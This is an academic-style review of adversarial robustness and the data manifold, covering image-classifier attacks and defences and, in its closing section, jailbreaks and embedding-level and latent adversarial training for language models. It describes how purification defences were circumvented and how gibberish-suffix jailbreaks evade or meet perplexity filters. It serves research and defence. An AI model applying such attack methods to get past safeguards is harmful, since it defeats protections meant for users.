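To measure the two kinds of robustness, Srinivas and Bordt trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the gradient's length, with random noise, or with a ball attack, each at a range of strengths. They estimated 128 tangent directions at each image with an autoencoder, as Shamir and colleagues did. Then they applied random tangent and random normal perturbations of the same length and recorded how much the class probabilities changed. All three training methods led through the same three regimes:

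| Regime | Response to normal perturbations | Response to tangent perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | above the tangent response, but falling | roughly constant | high |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | below the tangent response | roughly constant | high |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falls steeply |

The regimes are defined by the shapes of the curves and have no fixed numerical boundaries. In the middle regime, gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. In the last regime, this similarity declined along with accuracy.

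The test with perturbations of equal length sets a lower bar than the theorem might suggest. The autoencoder gives 128 tangent directions and 2,944 normal ones. A random perturbation of fixed length spreads over all the directions available to it, so the two responses are equal when

|g_n|² / 2944 = |g_t|² / 128

where g_t is the tangent part of the gradient. The normal part then still makes up 96% of the gradient's squared length, the same as in a random vector. A network can therefore pass from the weak to the Bayes-aligned regime while its gradient points almost entirely off the manifold.

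Standard networks were on the other side of this crossing, so their normal share was above 96%. Shamir and colleagues' measurement on CIFAR-10 implies a normal share of about 97%. Both results depend on similar autoencoders, so they may have the same errors.

Srinivas and Bordt explain the order of the regimes by splitting the gradient penalty:

λ|g|² = λ|g_t|² + λ|g_n|²

A network must respond to some changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so lowering the tangent term eventually conflicts with accuracy. Fitting the training data requires no response to changes normal to the manifold, just as it left the frozen normal weights unchanged, so the network can lower the normal term without losing accuracy. This reasoning is informal and does not prove that training must follow this order. If it holds in general, robust accuracy in the whole ball combines the effect of lowering the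 normal term, which is desirable, with that of lowering the tangent term, which can go too far. The paper suggests that benchmarks should separate the two, and that no network should be trained to be more robust than the best possible classifier.

### Training on perturbed images with wrong labels

Suppose a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs. A person wouldn't notice it, but a network trained for accuracy could use it, and an attacker could then make the network classify a dog as a cat by adding the texture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many perturbations work this way. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image. A feature is useful if its value correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker can destroy that correlation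 with an allowed perturbation.

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, they ran the following experiment:

1. Train a standard network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the perturbed image with the target class. A picture of a dog may now have the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
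4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version, the target was random, so the visible content had almost no relation to the label. In the other, each class always had the same target, so the visible content was consistently misleading, and a network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would label clean images of dogs as "cats".

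| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All three figures for each dataset are accuracies on clean test images. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a small part of the result could come from visible features that the perturbation slightly strengthened. Visible features work against the correct answer when the targets are fixed, so the 43.7% accuracy is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also distinguish the classes in ordinary images.

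This conflicts with the strictest form of the off-manifold account. For example, the corner pixel is black in every clean image. If the attack brightened it whenever the target was "cat", the new network would learn to associate a bright corner with "cat", which would be useless on clean images. The accuracy in the experiment must therefore come from patterns that vary among clean images.

Less strict forms are compatible with the result, since the low-variance directions that Haldar and colleagues call off-manifold can contain such patterns. Curvature is another explanation, because a direction that is normal to the manifold at a photograph of a dog may be tangent to it at a photograph of a cat. A perturbation in that direction can move the dog photograph off the manifold and still contain a pattern found in real cats. The experiment shows that perturbations contain useful information, but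 it does not measure how far the perturbed images are from the manifold.

### Perturbations without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations for which the same experiment fails. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of one network f towards a target class. Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starting weights and changed the attack so that it lowers the sum of two losses:

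loss of f for the target class + average loss of the ten networks for the correct class

The perturbation has to fool f while the other ten networks still classify the input correctly. If it added a real feature of the target class, those networks would tend to respond to it too, and the second term would rise. Under the L-infinity norm at radius 8/255, the method fooled f almost as often as PGD did, but the perturbations rarely fooled a newly trained network not used in the attack.

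| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network trained on relabelled images: accuracy with correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy with shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

For the last two rows, Nakkiran always targeted the next class in the list and trained a new network on the relabelled images. "Shifted labels" means that the test images are relabelled in the same way. A network trained on images with the featureless perturbations learned to match the visible content to the shifted label, as one would expect if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

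The frozen-weights account predicts perturbations of this kind, because the frozen weights differ between networks and an attack that exploits them in one network should not affect another. Nakkiran likewise describes the gradient as a feature component along the manifold plus a random component off it, and says the new attack is meant to step only off the manifold. This account of the attack is an interpretation, because the experiment selects perturbations by how other networks respond, not by their direction. Perturbations could also fail to transfer because they lead to mistakes on the manifold that other networks don't make.

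Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features. The example of the bank shows how to construct one on a thin manifold, by taking a robust feature and adding a large multiple of a quantity that is always zero for real inputs. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a faint but informative texture from an arbitrary slope in a normal direction. The relabelling experiment does, because an arbitrary slope gives no information about clean images.

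### Errors that need neither hidden features nor a thin manifold

In another example, Nakkiran used images that were all black or all white, apart from a little random noise in every pixel. The colour gives the class, but 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels could be fooled on almost every test image by changes of 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the data.

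The network had to bend its decision boundary sharply around the wrongly labelled examples, which left other images close to the boundary. The noise varies by up to 0.1 in every direction, so the data are not thin. There is also no faint texture to exploit. A change of 0.01 leaves about 95% of the pixels within the range that the noise already covers. These errors are closer to on-manifold errors caused by overfitting than to errors in directions that training never constrained.

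### Why both kinds of perturbation can coexist

The two sets of results are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations found by PGD contain useful features, and Nakkiran showed that the same ball also contains successful perturbations without them. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted such perturbations as real "bugs" and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features. They mainly argued that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

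A single perturbation can also combine a faint pattern that many networks use with changes that exploit slopes peculiar to the network under attack, because PGD raises the loss in any way it can. Success rates of 99.6% against the original network and 52.1% against new networks would be consistent with such a mixture, but they do not show the proportions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the meaning of "useful" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built training images that looked like noise to people and contained mainly the features used by a standard classifier. They trained models on these images with labels and with three methods that learn without labels, then divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained the same way on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for these non-robust features and 0.791 for features taken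 from a robust network. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features reached a ratio of 0.645 with labels but only 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, and not real features. The results also allow a milder reading, because a faint pattern can distinguish classes and still be of little use to a method that has no labels for identifying which faint patterns matter. The low ratios therefore don't refute the finding that these patterns help classify clean photographs.

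Later work gave less support to a related claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on images reduced to robust features gives a robust network, which would place the cause of vulnerability in the data. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that removing non-robust features from the data was not enough to make the networks robust. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was only 12.37%, even with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, half the usual one.

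### Transfer between models

An adversarial example transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. Transfer indirectly tests where perturbations come from. Perturbations that exploit only random slopes in normal directions should seldom transfer, while those that use faint patterns in the data should work on any model that has learned the same patterns. In the first model of Haldar and colleagues, even normal directions contain class information, so off-manifold perturbations could transfer too.

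Ilyas and colleagues tested the link between transfer and features by training five network designs on their relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between three designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

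*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes perturbations learned against one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and tested on four more ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. The perturbations also affected these models, and the effect was stronger on the ResNet-18s, which share the first model's design.

Transfer was much rarer in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tests models that compare satellite images taken at different times. The attacks succeeded in 88.11% of cases on the model they were made for and in 4.43% on other models, so most of what made the perturbations effective was specific to one model. The highest transfer rate was 26.59%, between two models with the same type of image encoder, and the rate in the reverse direction was 12.76%.

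*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) applies the off-manifold account to transfer between models. It argues that PGD drifts away from the manifold into regions where models disagree, so suppressing the off-manifold part of a perturbation should help it transfer. At every step, the attack applies an operation meant to bring the perturbed image closer to the manifold, then computes the gradient. Liu, Guo and Gao attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images and tested the perturbed images on 12 other models. The operation raised PGD's average success rate from 15.24% to 20.21%, and adding an improved starting point raised it to 28.59%.

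The support for the off-manifold account is weak because the default operation only resizes the image. Resizing removes fine detail, which is not the same as the part of a perturbation normal to the manifold, and earlier attacks had already used random resizing to improve transfer without reference to a manifold. Replacing resizing with diffusion models, which come closer to projecting the image onto the manifold, added another four to five percentage points in some cases. This fits the account somewhat better, although a diffusion model also changes the image in other ways.

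Liu and colleagues did not split the perturbations into tangent and normal parts. A more direct test would split them, scale both parts to the same length, and apply each to other models. The Squiggles drawings would suit this test because their tangent directions are known exactly.

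## Training and defence experiments that target one kind of perturbation

Measurements of a finished network show where its errors lie, but to find out what causes them, researchers can change the training and see which errors disappear. Some changes affect mainly one kind of error. Smaller starting weights protected small networks in normal directions but not along the data. Training on latent attacks lowered the test error on FONTS without stopping ball attacks, while noise training on Squiggles stopped most ball attacks. The standard method, adversarial training with a ball attack, trains on the worst point in the whole ball, wherever it lies, so it does not target one kind of error.

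### Adversarial training with a ball attack

Many recent robust networks use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's prediction and D measures how far two predictions differ. The first term rewards predicting the correct label on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the prediction within the ball, and a larger β gives it more weight.

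RobustBench ranks such networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network, so the ranking reflects the lowest accuracy anyone has found. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and ball | Models | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that model |
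|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 points | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 points | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The accuracy losses are rough estimates. For about half of the models, no accuracy figure exists for an ordinary model of the same design, so Bunzel used a related design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The ordinary and robust models were also trained differently, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data, which probably hides part of the loss of accuracy.

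Progress on ImageNet has been fast. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported a record of 38.61% at the same radius. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it may be missing better ones.

All four of the best models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing small deviations of its internal signals from their averages. On CIFAR-10, the modified network scored 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD, three points more than under AutoAttack, so the choice of attack alone can change the score by a few points.

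One would expect ordinary accuracy to fall if the ball contains useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues showed that small perturbations can carry information about the class. A network that must ignore every change of that size loses this information along with its arbitrary slopes in directions normal to the data manifold. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls less than half as much with the smaller L2 ball as with the L-infinity ball, whose corners are more than three times as far from the centre.

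### More training images from generators

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training needs many more examples than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced the missing images with diffusion models and similar generators. Their largest network saw 300 million different generated images, mixed with real ones at a rate of seven to one. It reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The previous record was about 71%. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this network first on CIFAR-10, although the leaderboard figures in *VanillaBench* put the *MeanSparse* network 1.6 points ahead.)

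Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%. Real photographs are therefore not essential once a good generator exists.

To separate the effects of size, data and image quality, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images from seven generators. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

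where N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, while E remains however large the network and the dataset become. B and E also depend on the quality of the images, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones.

The best way to divide extra computing power between more images and a larger network depended on the quality of the generated images, because adding images helps less when they are unrealistic. With the worst generator, it was best to spend ten times as much computation on about 1.9 times as many images, with most of the increase going into a larger network. With one of the best generators, the optimal increase was about 2.7 times as many images.

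Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theory suggests one reason for the gain. Balls around a few training points cover very little of the tube around the manifold, and each realistic generated image adds a ball elsewhere along the manifold. The generated images add variety along the manifold, while the attack within each ball adds perturbations in the normal directions. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and more data could also help for reasons unrelated to coverage.

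The fitted formula also implies that accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training the record network took a little over 10²¹.

### Perturbed images that people also misread

One explanation for a limit on robust accuracy below 100% is that some points in the ball no longer belong to the original class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the perturbed images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed images.

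The three people classified about 64% of the perturbed images correctly on average. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit in the formula.

The attack caused only some of these human errors. People averaged about 89% accuracy on the unaltered versions, 25 points higher than on the attacked ones. The errors they would have made anyway account for about 3 of the 9.5 points by which they fell short of a perfect score. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the ones that fool a robust network are probably harder than average.

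Bartoldson and colleagues called a perturbed image valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the image look like that class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

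Three labellers from the research team are too few for a precise estimate, and the team has put some of the images in a public quiz. But the study changes how one should read the usual benchmark, because it shows that the ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image can contain a real change of class. The ball had seemed too small for that because attacks on ordinary networks usually find easier errors closer to the image. Once training has removed those errors, the attack finds points where the true label changes, and the adversarial loss penalises the correct answer there.

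### Models that ignore real changes of class

When a perturbation changes the label that people give an input, a network can lower its adversarial loss at the perturbed point only by keeping the old label. Tramèr and colleagues call a point where the network does this an invariance adversarial example.

Choosing a better radius does not solve the problem in general. Let ε* be the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the true class of an image. Some longer perturbations, such as faint noise spread over every pixel, leave the class unchanged. If training uses a radius below ε*, the model may still fail on that noise. If the radius is large enough to include the noise, the model must also ignore the perturbation that changes the class. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same length was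 practically invisible.

A different measure of distance could avoid the conflict only if it placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as classification itself because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, anyone who had one could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example.

They tested several MNIST networks on perturbed digits that people now labelled differently. At an L-infinity radius of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the digits. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against attacks within that radius agreed on none. These percentages rest on a few dozen digits at most. In a further series of networks, training at radii below 0.1 was enough to make agreement worse than in an ordinary network. The test digits had changed by at least 0.3,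 so the networks' insensitivity extends beyond the radius used in training.

A network can ignore real changes of class and still score well on the test set, as a simplified version of an example by Tramèr and colleagues shows. The true class is the sign of a feature x₁, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is either +1 or −1. In the full population, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting the class. But the people who collected the dataset removed unusual examples, and x₂ matches the class in 99% of those that remain.

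A model that uses only x₂ is 99% accurate on this dataset, even when an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.99. A change of just over 0.5 in x₁ reverses the true class, but the model's prediction stays the same. The dataset rarely exposes this mistake because x₁ and x₂ disagree in only 1% of examples.

This is another way in which data can leave a classifier undetermined off the manifold. Frozen weights make the output too steep in directions where it should stay constant, whereas here it is too flat in a direction where the class changes, because the dataset covers fewer inputs than people can label. Lower sensitivity off the data manifold is therefore not always an improvement, though it helps when people would still give the original label.

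Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by shifting and rotating the training digits as well as perturbing them, which breaks some of the accidental correlations. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Separate penalties for tangent and normal directions

If one radius can't suit every direction, a method could use one limit along the manifold and another off it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, did this for training sets in which most images have no label. Their starting point was virtual adversarial training, which finds the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most within an L2 ball and penalises that change. It needs no label, because it compares two predictions. Yu and colleagues replaced this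 penalty with two:

labelled loss + α₁ · R_tangent + α₂ · R_normal + α₃ · entropy

R_tangent is the largest change in the prediction that a tangent perturbation can cause, and R_normal is the largest that a normal perturbation can cause. The last term encourages confident predictions.

An encoder and a generator supply the tangent directions. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the latent code. A small change η in the code then moves the image by about Jη. For small perturbations r, the change of prediction is approximately

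½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. There is no linear term because the change is zero, and so at its minimum, when r is zero. The worst tangent perturbation is the r = Jη that maximises this expression subject to

ηᵀJᵀJη ≤ ε²

The left side is the squared L2 length of Jη, so ε measures distance in pixel space, although the search runs over latent codes. This avoids a weakness of most latent attacks, whose radius η gives little indication of how far the image moves. The matrices are too large to form explicitly, but each step of the search needs only matrix-vector products, which take a few extra passes through the networks.

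An artificial example shows why separate limits can help. The data lie on two circles, one per class, with radii 0.9 and 1.1. Only three points on each circle are labelled, and another 3,000 points are unlabelled. Predictions should change little over long distances along each circle, so that the labels spread around it, but they must change across the 0.2 gap between the circles. A single perturbation radius cannot suit both, and virtual adversarial training, which uses one, had an error rate of 23.80%. Separate penalties using the true tangent directions reduced the error rate to 9.90%, and adding the entropy term reduced it to zero. With tangent directions from an autoencoder, the error rate was 12.45%.

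Yu and colleagues then removed each penalty in turn on real images. The table gives test error, so lower is better.

| Penalty | FashionMNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty for all directions | 14.51% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent only | 14.02% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal only | 15.44% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
| Tangent and normal | 12.86% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

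Using the tangent and normal penalties together worked best on every dataset. The tangent penalty mattered more on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the normal penalty mattered more on SVHN. So stability off the manifold can also help ordinary accuracy, perhaps because real images contain noise that moves them slightly off any smooth surface.

The experiment only partly separates tangent from normal directions. The normal perturbation only had to be roughly perpendicular to one direction, the worst tangent perturbation, because keeping it perpendicular to the whole tangent space would have taken too much computation. On FashionMNIST, where the latent code has 128 numbers, the normal perturbation could still include components along up to 127 other tangent directions. The combined method also had two radii to tune, while virtual adversarial training has one, which could explain part of the combined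 method's advantage.

Yu and colleagues measured test error with few labels and did not attack the trained networks, so their results don't show whether the normal penalty made the networks robust to ball attacks.

### Training on both attacks with an exact generator

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) attacked their networks and built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They chose 76,680 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes and trained StyleGAN, a generator, on most of them. For each photograph, they searched for the generator's closest output, judged by pixel differences and a measure of visual similarity, and replaced the photograph with it. Every image in the new dataset, OM-ImageNet, is therefore the generator's output g(w) for a known code w.

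Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the losses from a ball attack and a latent attack:

max over δ of L(g(w) + δ, y) + max over λ of L(g(w + λ), y)

The first attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255, and the second could change each number in the code by up to 0.02. Both used five PGD steps in training and 50 in testing.

Lin and colleagues found that training with either the latent attack or the ball attack gave little protection against the other. The cross-table of Xiao and colleagues shows the same pattern, but it is not independent evidence, because eleven of the twelve numbers in its ImageNet rows are identical to those of Lin and colleagues. Those numbers therefore describe ten classes of generated images, not ordinary ImageNet. The twelfth number, 0.03% for latent training under the ball attack, comes from a different network that Lin and colleagues trained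 with a single-step latent attack. The network in the rest of that row scored 0.25% under the ball attack.

The tests with attacks that none of the networks was trained on are more revealing. Some of these attacks add adversarially chosen fog or snow, or alter the image through JPEG compression. The last two columns of the table use the original photographs instead of StyleGAN's versions.

| Training | Fog | Snow | JPEG | L2 ball | Photographs, unaltered | Photographs, L-infinity ball |
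|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.70% | 67.21% | 0.00% |
| Ball attack | 19.76% | 46.39% | 10.23% | 41.98% | 71.08% | 37.32% |
| Latent attack | 22.39% | 28.38% | 0.49% | 5.92% | 73.88% | 0.35% |
| Both | 31.78% | 51.19% | 14.31% | 51.36% | 74.72% | 34.63% |

Latent training alone gave almost no protection under L2, but adding it to ball training raised L2 accuracy by nine points. About half of this gain could reflect the higher accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 73.31% to 77.96%. The rest is consistent with the theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which the most damaging perturbations combine movement along and off the manifold. Training on both attacks also doubles the number of perturbed images per step, and Lin and colleagues did not compare it with ball training given the same extra computation. When they used TRADES instead, adding the latent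 attack again helped against fog, JPEG and L2, but it did not help against snow and lowered accuracy under the L-infinity ball attack from 46.06% to 42.57%.

The unaltered photographs lie off StyleGAN's manifold, but no attacker chose the displacement. The ordinary network's accuracy was 7.5 points lower on these photographs than on generated images. The adversarially trained networks, including those trained only on latent attacks, lost between 1.6 and 4.2 points. Random displacement off the training manifold therefore did much less harm than a ball attack, which reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

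OM-ImageNet has an exact manifold but inexact labels. Each generated image keeps the label of the original photograph, even if StyleGAN lost or blurred the object. The latent attack can also change an image's true class, because there is no separate generator for each class to prevent this. Lin and colleagues did not ask people to label the perturbed images.

### Projecting an input before classifying it

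Unlike the methods above, which change the classifier, projection defences move each input to a nearby point on the data manifold before classification. This should remove adversarial perturbations if they point mostly off the manifold.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2017), uses a generative model that assigns every image a probability. The defence adjusts the pixels, within a small distance of the input, to make the image more probable. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), searches for the latent code z whose output G(z) is closest to the input, then passes G(z) to the classifier. Both did well in their original tests.

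Those tests did not attack the whole system strongly enough. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input, which has to pass through the cleaning step. PixelDefend cleans an input through a long series of discrete choices and Defense-GAN by running its own optimisation, and neither process gives a useful gradient. An attacker who ignores the cleaning step and attacks only the classifier finds perturbations that the cleaning then removes.

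In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a simple way round this. A cleaning function c should return something close to its input, so c(x) ≈ x and its slope is roughly that of a function that does nothing. The attack runs as follows:

1. Clean the current perturbed image and classify the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image.
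3. Apply that gradient to the uncleaned image, as if the cleaning step had not been there.
4. Project back into the ball and repeat.

The gradient is only approximate, but over many steps it leads to perturbations that survive the cleaning. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% at an L-infinity radius of about 8/255.

The same attack succeeded against Defense-GAN on 45% of MNIST images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect projection onto those outputs would leave such images unchanged, so it would offer no protection against them. Defense-GAN kept some of its accuracy because its imperfect search changed these images too.

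On CIFAR-10, on-manifold errors can be very close to an image. Fawzi and colleagues measured the distance to such errors along a generator's manifold as 0.59% of the image's L2 norm. For an image whose colour values are all 0.5, that is a distance of about 0.16, compared with 1.74 for the corners of the usual L-infinity ball.

Researchers later revived the idea with diffusion models. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough random noise to an image to obscure a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. With a moderately large classifier, its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%, several points above the best adversarial training of the time.

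The noise makes this defence hard to test. Two runs on the same image give different results, so an attacker has to average gradients over many runs, each of which passes through the diffusion model many times. RobustBench restricts the models it accepts because standard attacks can't reliably test defences that have random outputs or run an optimisation internally. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used attacks better suited to such defences and found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was less than 50%.

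In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found that earlier attacks had computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion model. They also objected to testing each perturbed image on a single random run, since a real attacker can resubmit the same image until one run fails. When they corrected both problems, the defence failed. Taking a majority vote over many cleaned copies restored part of the robustness, but a stronger attack that made changes across larger areas of the image defeated the vote too.

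According to *DiffBreak*, a successful attack works mainly on the diffusion model, steering the cleaning so that the classifier assigns the output to another class. The defence relies on the cleaning step to project any input in the perturbation ball back to a harmless nearby image, but training does not guarantee this. The cleaning network was trained on images with random noise, which almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose, so its behaviour on attacked images can be as unconstrained as that of the classifier it protects.

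The failures of these defences therefore do little to refute the off-manifold account. The account implies that an exact projection onto the manifold would remove errors in normal directions, but none of these defences projects exactly. PixelDefend's failure under a better attack does not show whether the perturbations pointed along the manifold or away from it. Defense-GAN's outputs include adversarial examples, which is evidence against the strongest version of the account, in which all errors lie off the manifold. However, a generator's outputs only estimate where real images lie. A projection defence that survived every attack would not prove the account either, because cleaning an image also removes fine detail that varies among real photographs.

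## Language models: perturbed embeddings and hidden activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. No text lies partway between two tokens, so a sentence can't change by a tiny amount the way a photograph can. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token.

A language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which produces new lists called hidden activations. A Llama model with eight billion parameters uses 4,096 numbers per token. Because these numbers can vary continuously, researchers can draw an L2 ball around an embedding or an activation and search it with PGD, as they do with images. But almost none of the points in the ball come from any text, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length and the ball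 contains infinitely many points.

### Two meanings of "on-manifold"

For language models, "on-manifold" can describe a prompt or an activation. An on-manifold prompt is the kind of text people are likely to write. An on-manifold activation is one that real text produces, and the set of all such activations is the activation manifold.

Some attacks append a string of tokens that looks like gibberish. The resulting text is very unlikely, but its activations are still ones that text can produce. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO* that a filter for improbable text easily catches such prompts. The filter doesn't catch readable prompts that trick the model. A perturbed embedding isn't text, so only someone with direct access to the model's internals could use it as an attack.

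Researchers usually estimate the activation manifold from ordinary text such as web pages. The activations of a gibberish prompt may therefore lie off the estimated manifold, even though text produced them.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with a request it would normally refuse. Adversarial training against jailbreaks needs a supply of them, and searching for effective token sequences is slow. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings instead, so that PGD could do the search. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective, which training minimises, as

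−α · E[ log p(safe answer | e + δ) − log p(harmful answer | e + δ) ] − E[ log p(good answer | ordinary prompt) ]

Here e is the embeddings of a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most probable while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The part weighted by α trains the model to refuse under attack, and the rest preserves its ordinary ability.

A model that is robust throughout the perturbation ball is robust to any text whose embeddings lie inside it. This guarantee covers few jailbreaks, because they usually replace or add whole tokens and so fall outside the ball. If training on perturbed embeddings protects against jailbreaks, the protection has to generalise beyond the perturbations used in training.

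Fu and Wang proved a result of this kind for a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns to predict numbers from examples in its prompt. They bounded its error when an attacker alters some of the examples, and the bound falls as the training radius ε grows. The model's embedding step multiplies each input by a matrix, which stretches a change in the input by at most a factor of s. Training at radius ε therefore covers every input change of length up to ε/s. But the inputs are lists of real numbers, so the theorem does not cover the step from continuous perturbations to discrete tokens.

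The bound is best when the matrix stretches no direction by very much or very little, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance in stretching across directions. In tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty improved the balance between robustness and ordinary ability. Another way to narrow the gap between embeddings and text is to train on both. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real tokens and takes about as long as training on embeddings alone.

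### Latent adversarial training

The perturbation can also go deeper into the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into the layers f before a chosen point and the layers g after it, and minimise

Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y )

Latent adversarial training adds δ directly to the activations, so it amounts to training with a ball attack inside the network. It uses no generator, unlike the latent attacks of earlier sections, which change a generator's code so that the result stays on an estimated manifold of images. Casper and colleagues only clip each activation to the range found in the current batch, which still allows many activations off the activation manifold.

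The language model experiment used human-written adversarial texts to test a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. The area under a curve measured the trade-off between ordinary and adversarial performance. Perturbing hidden activations improved this area by only 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings did. On ImageNet, the corresponding advantage of perturbing hidden activations over perturbing images was 68% against 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

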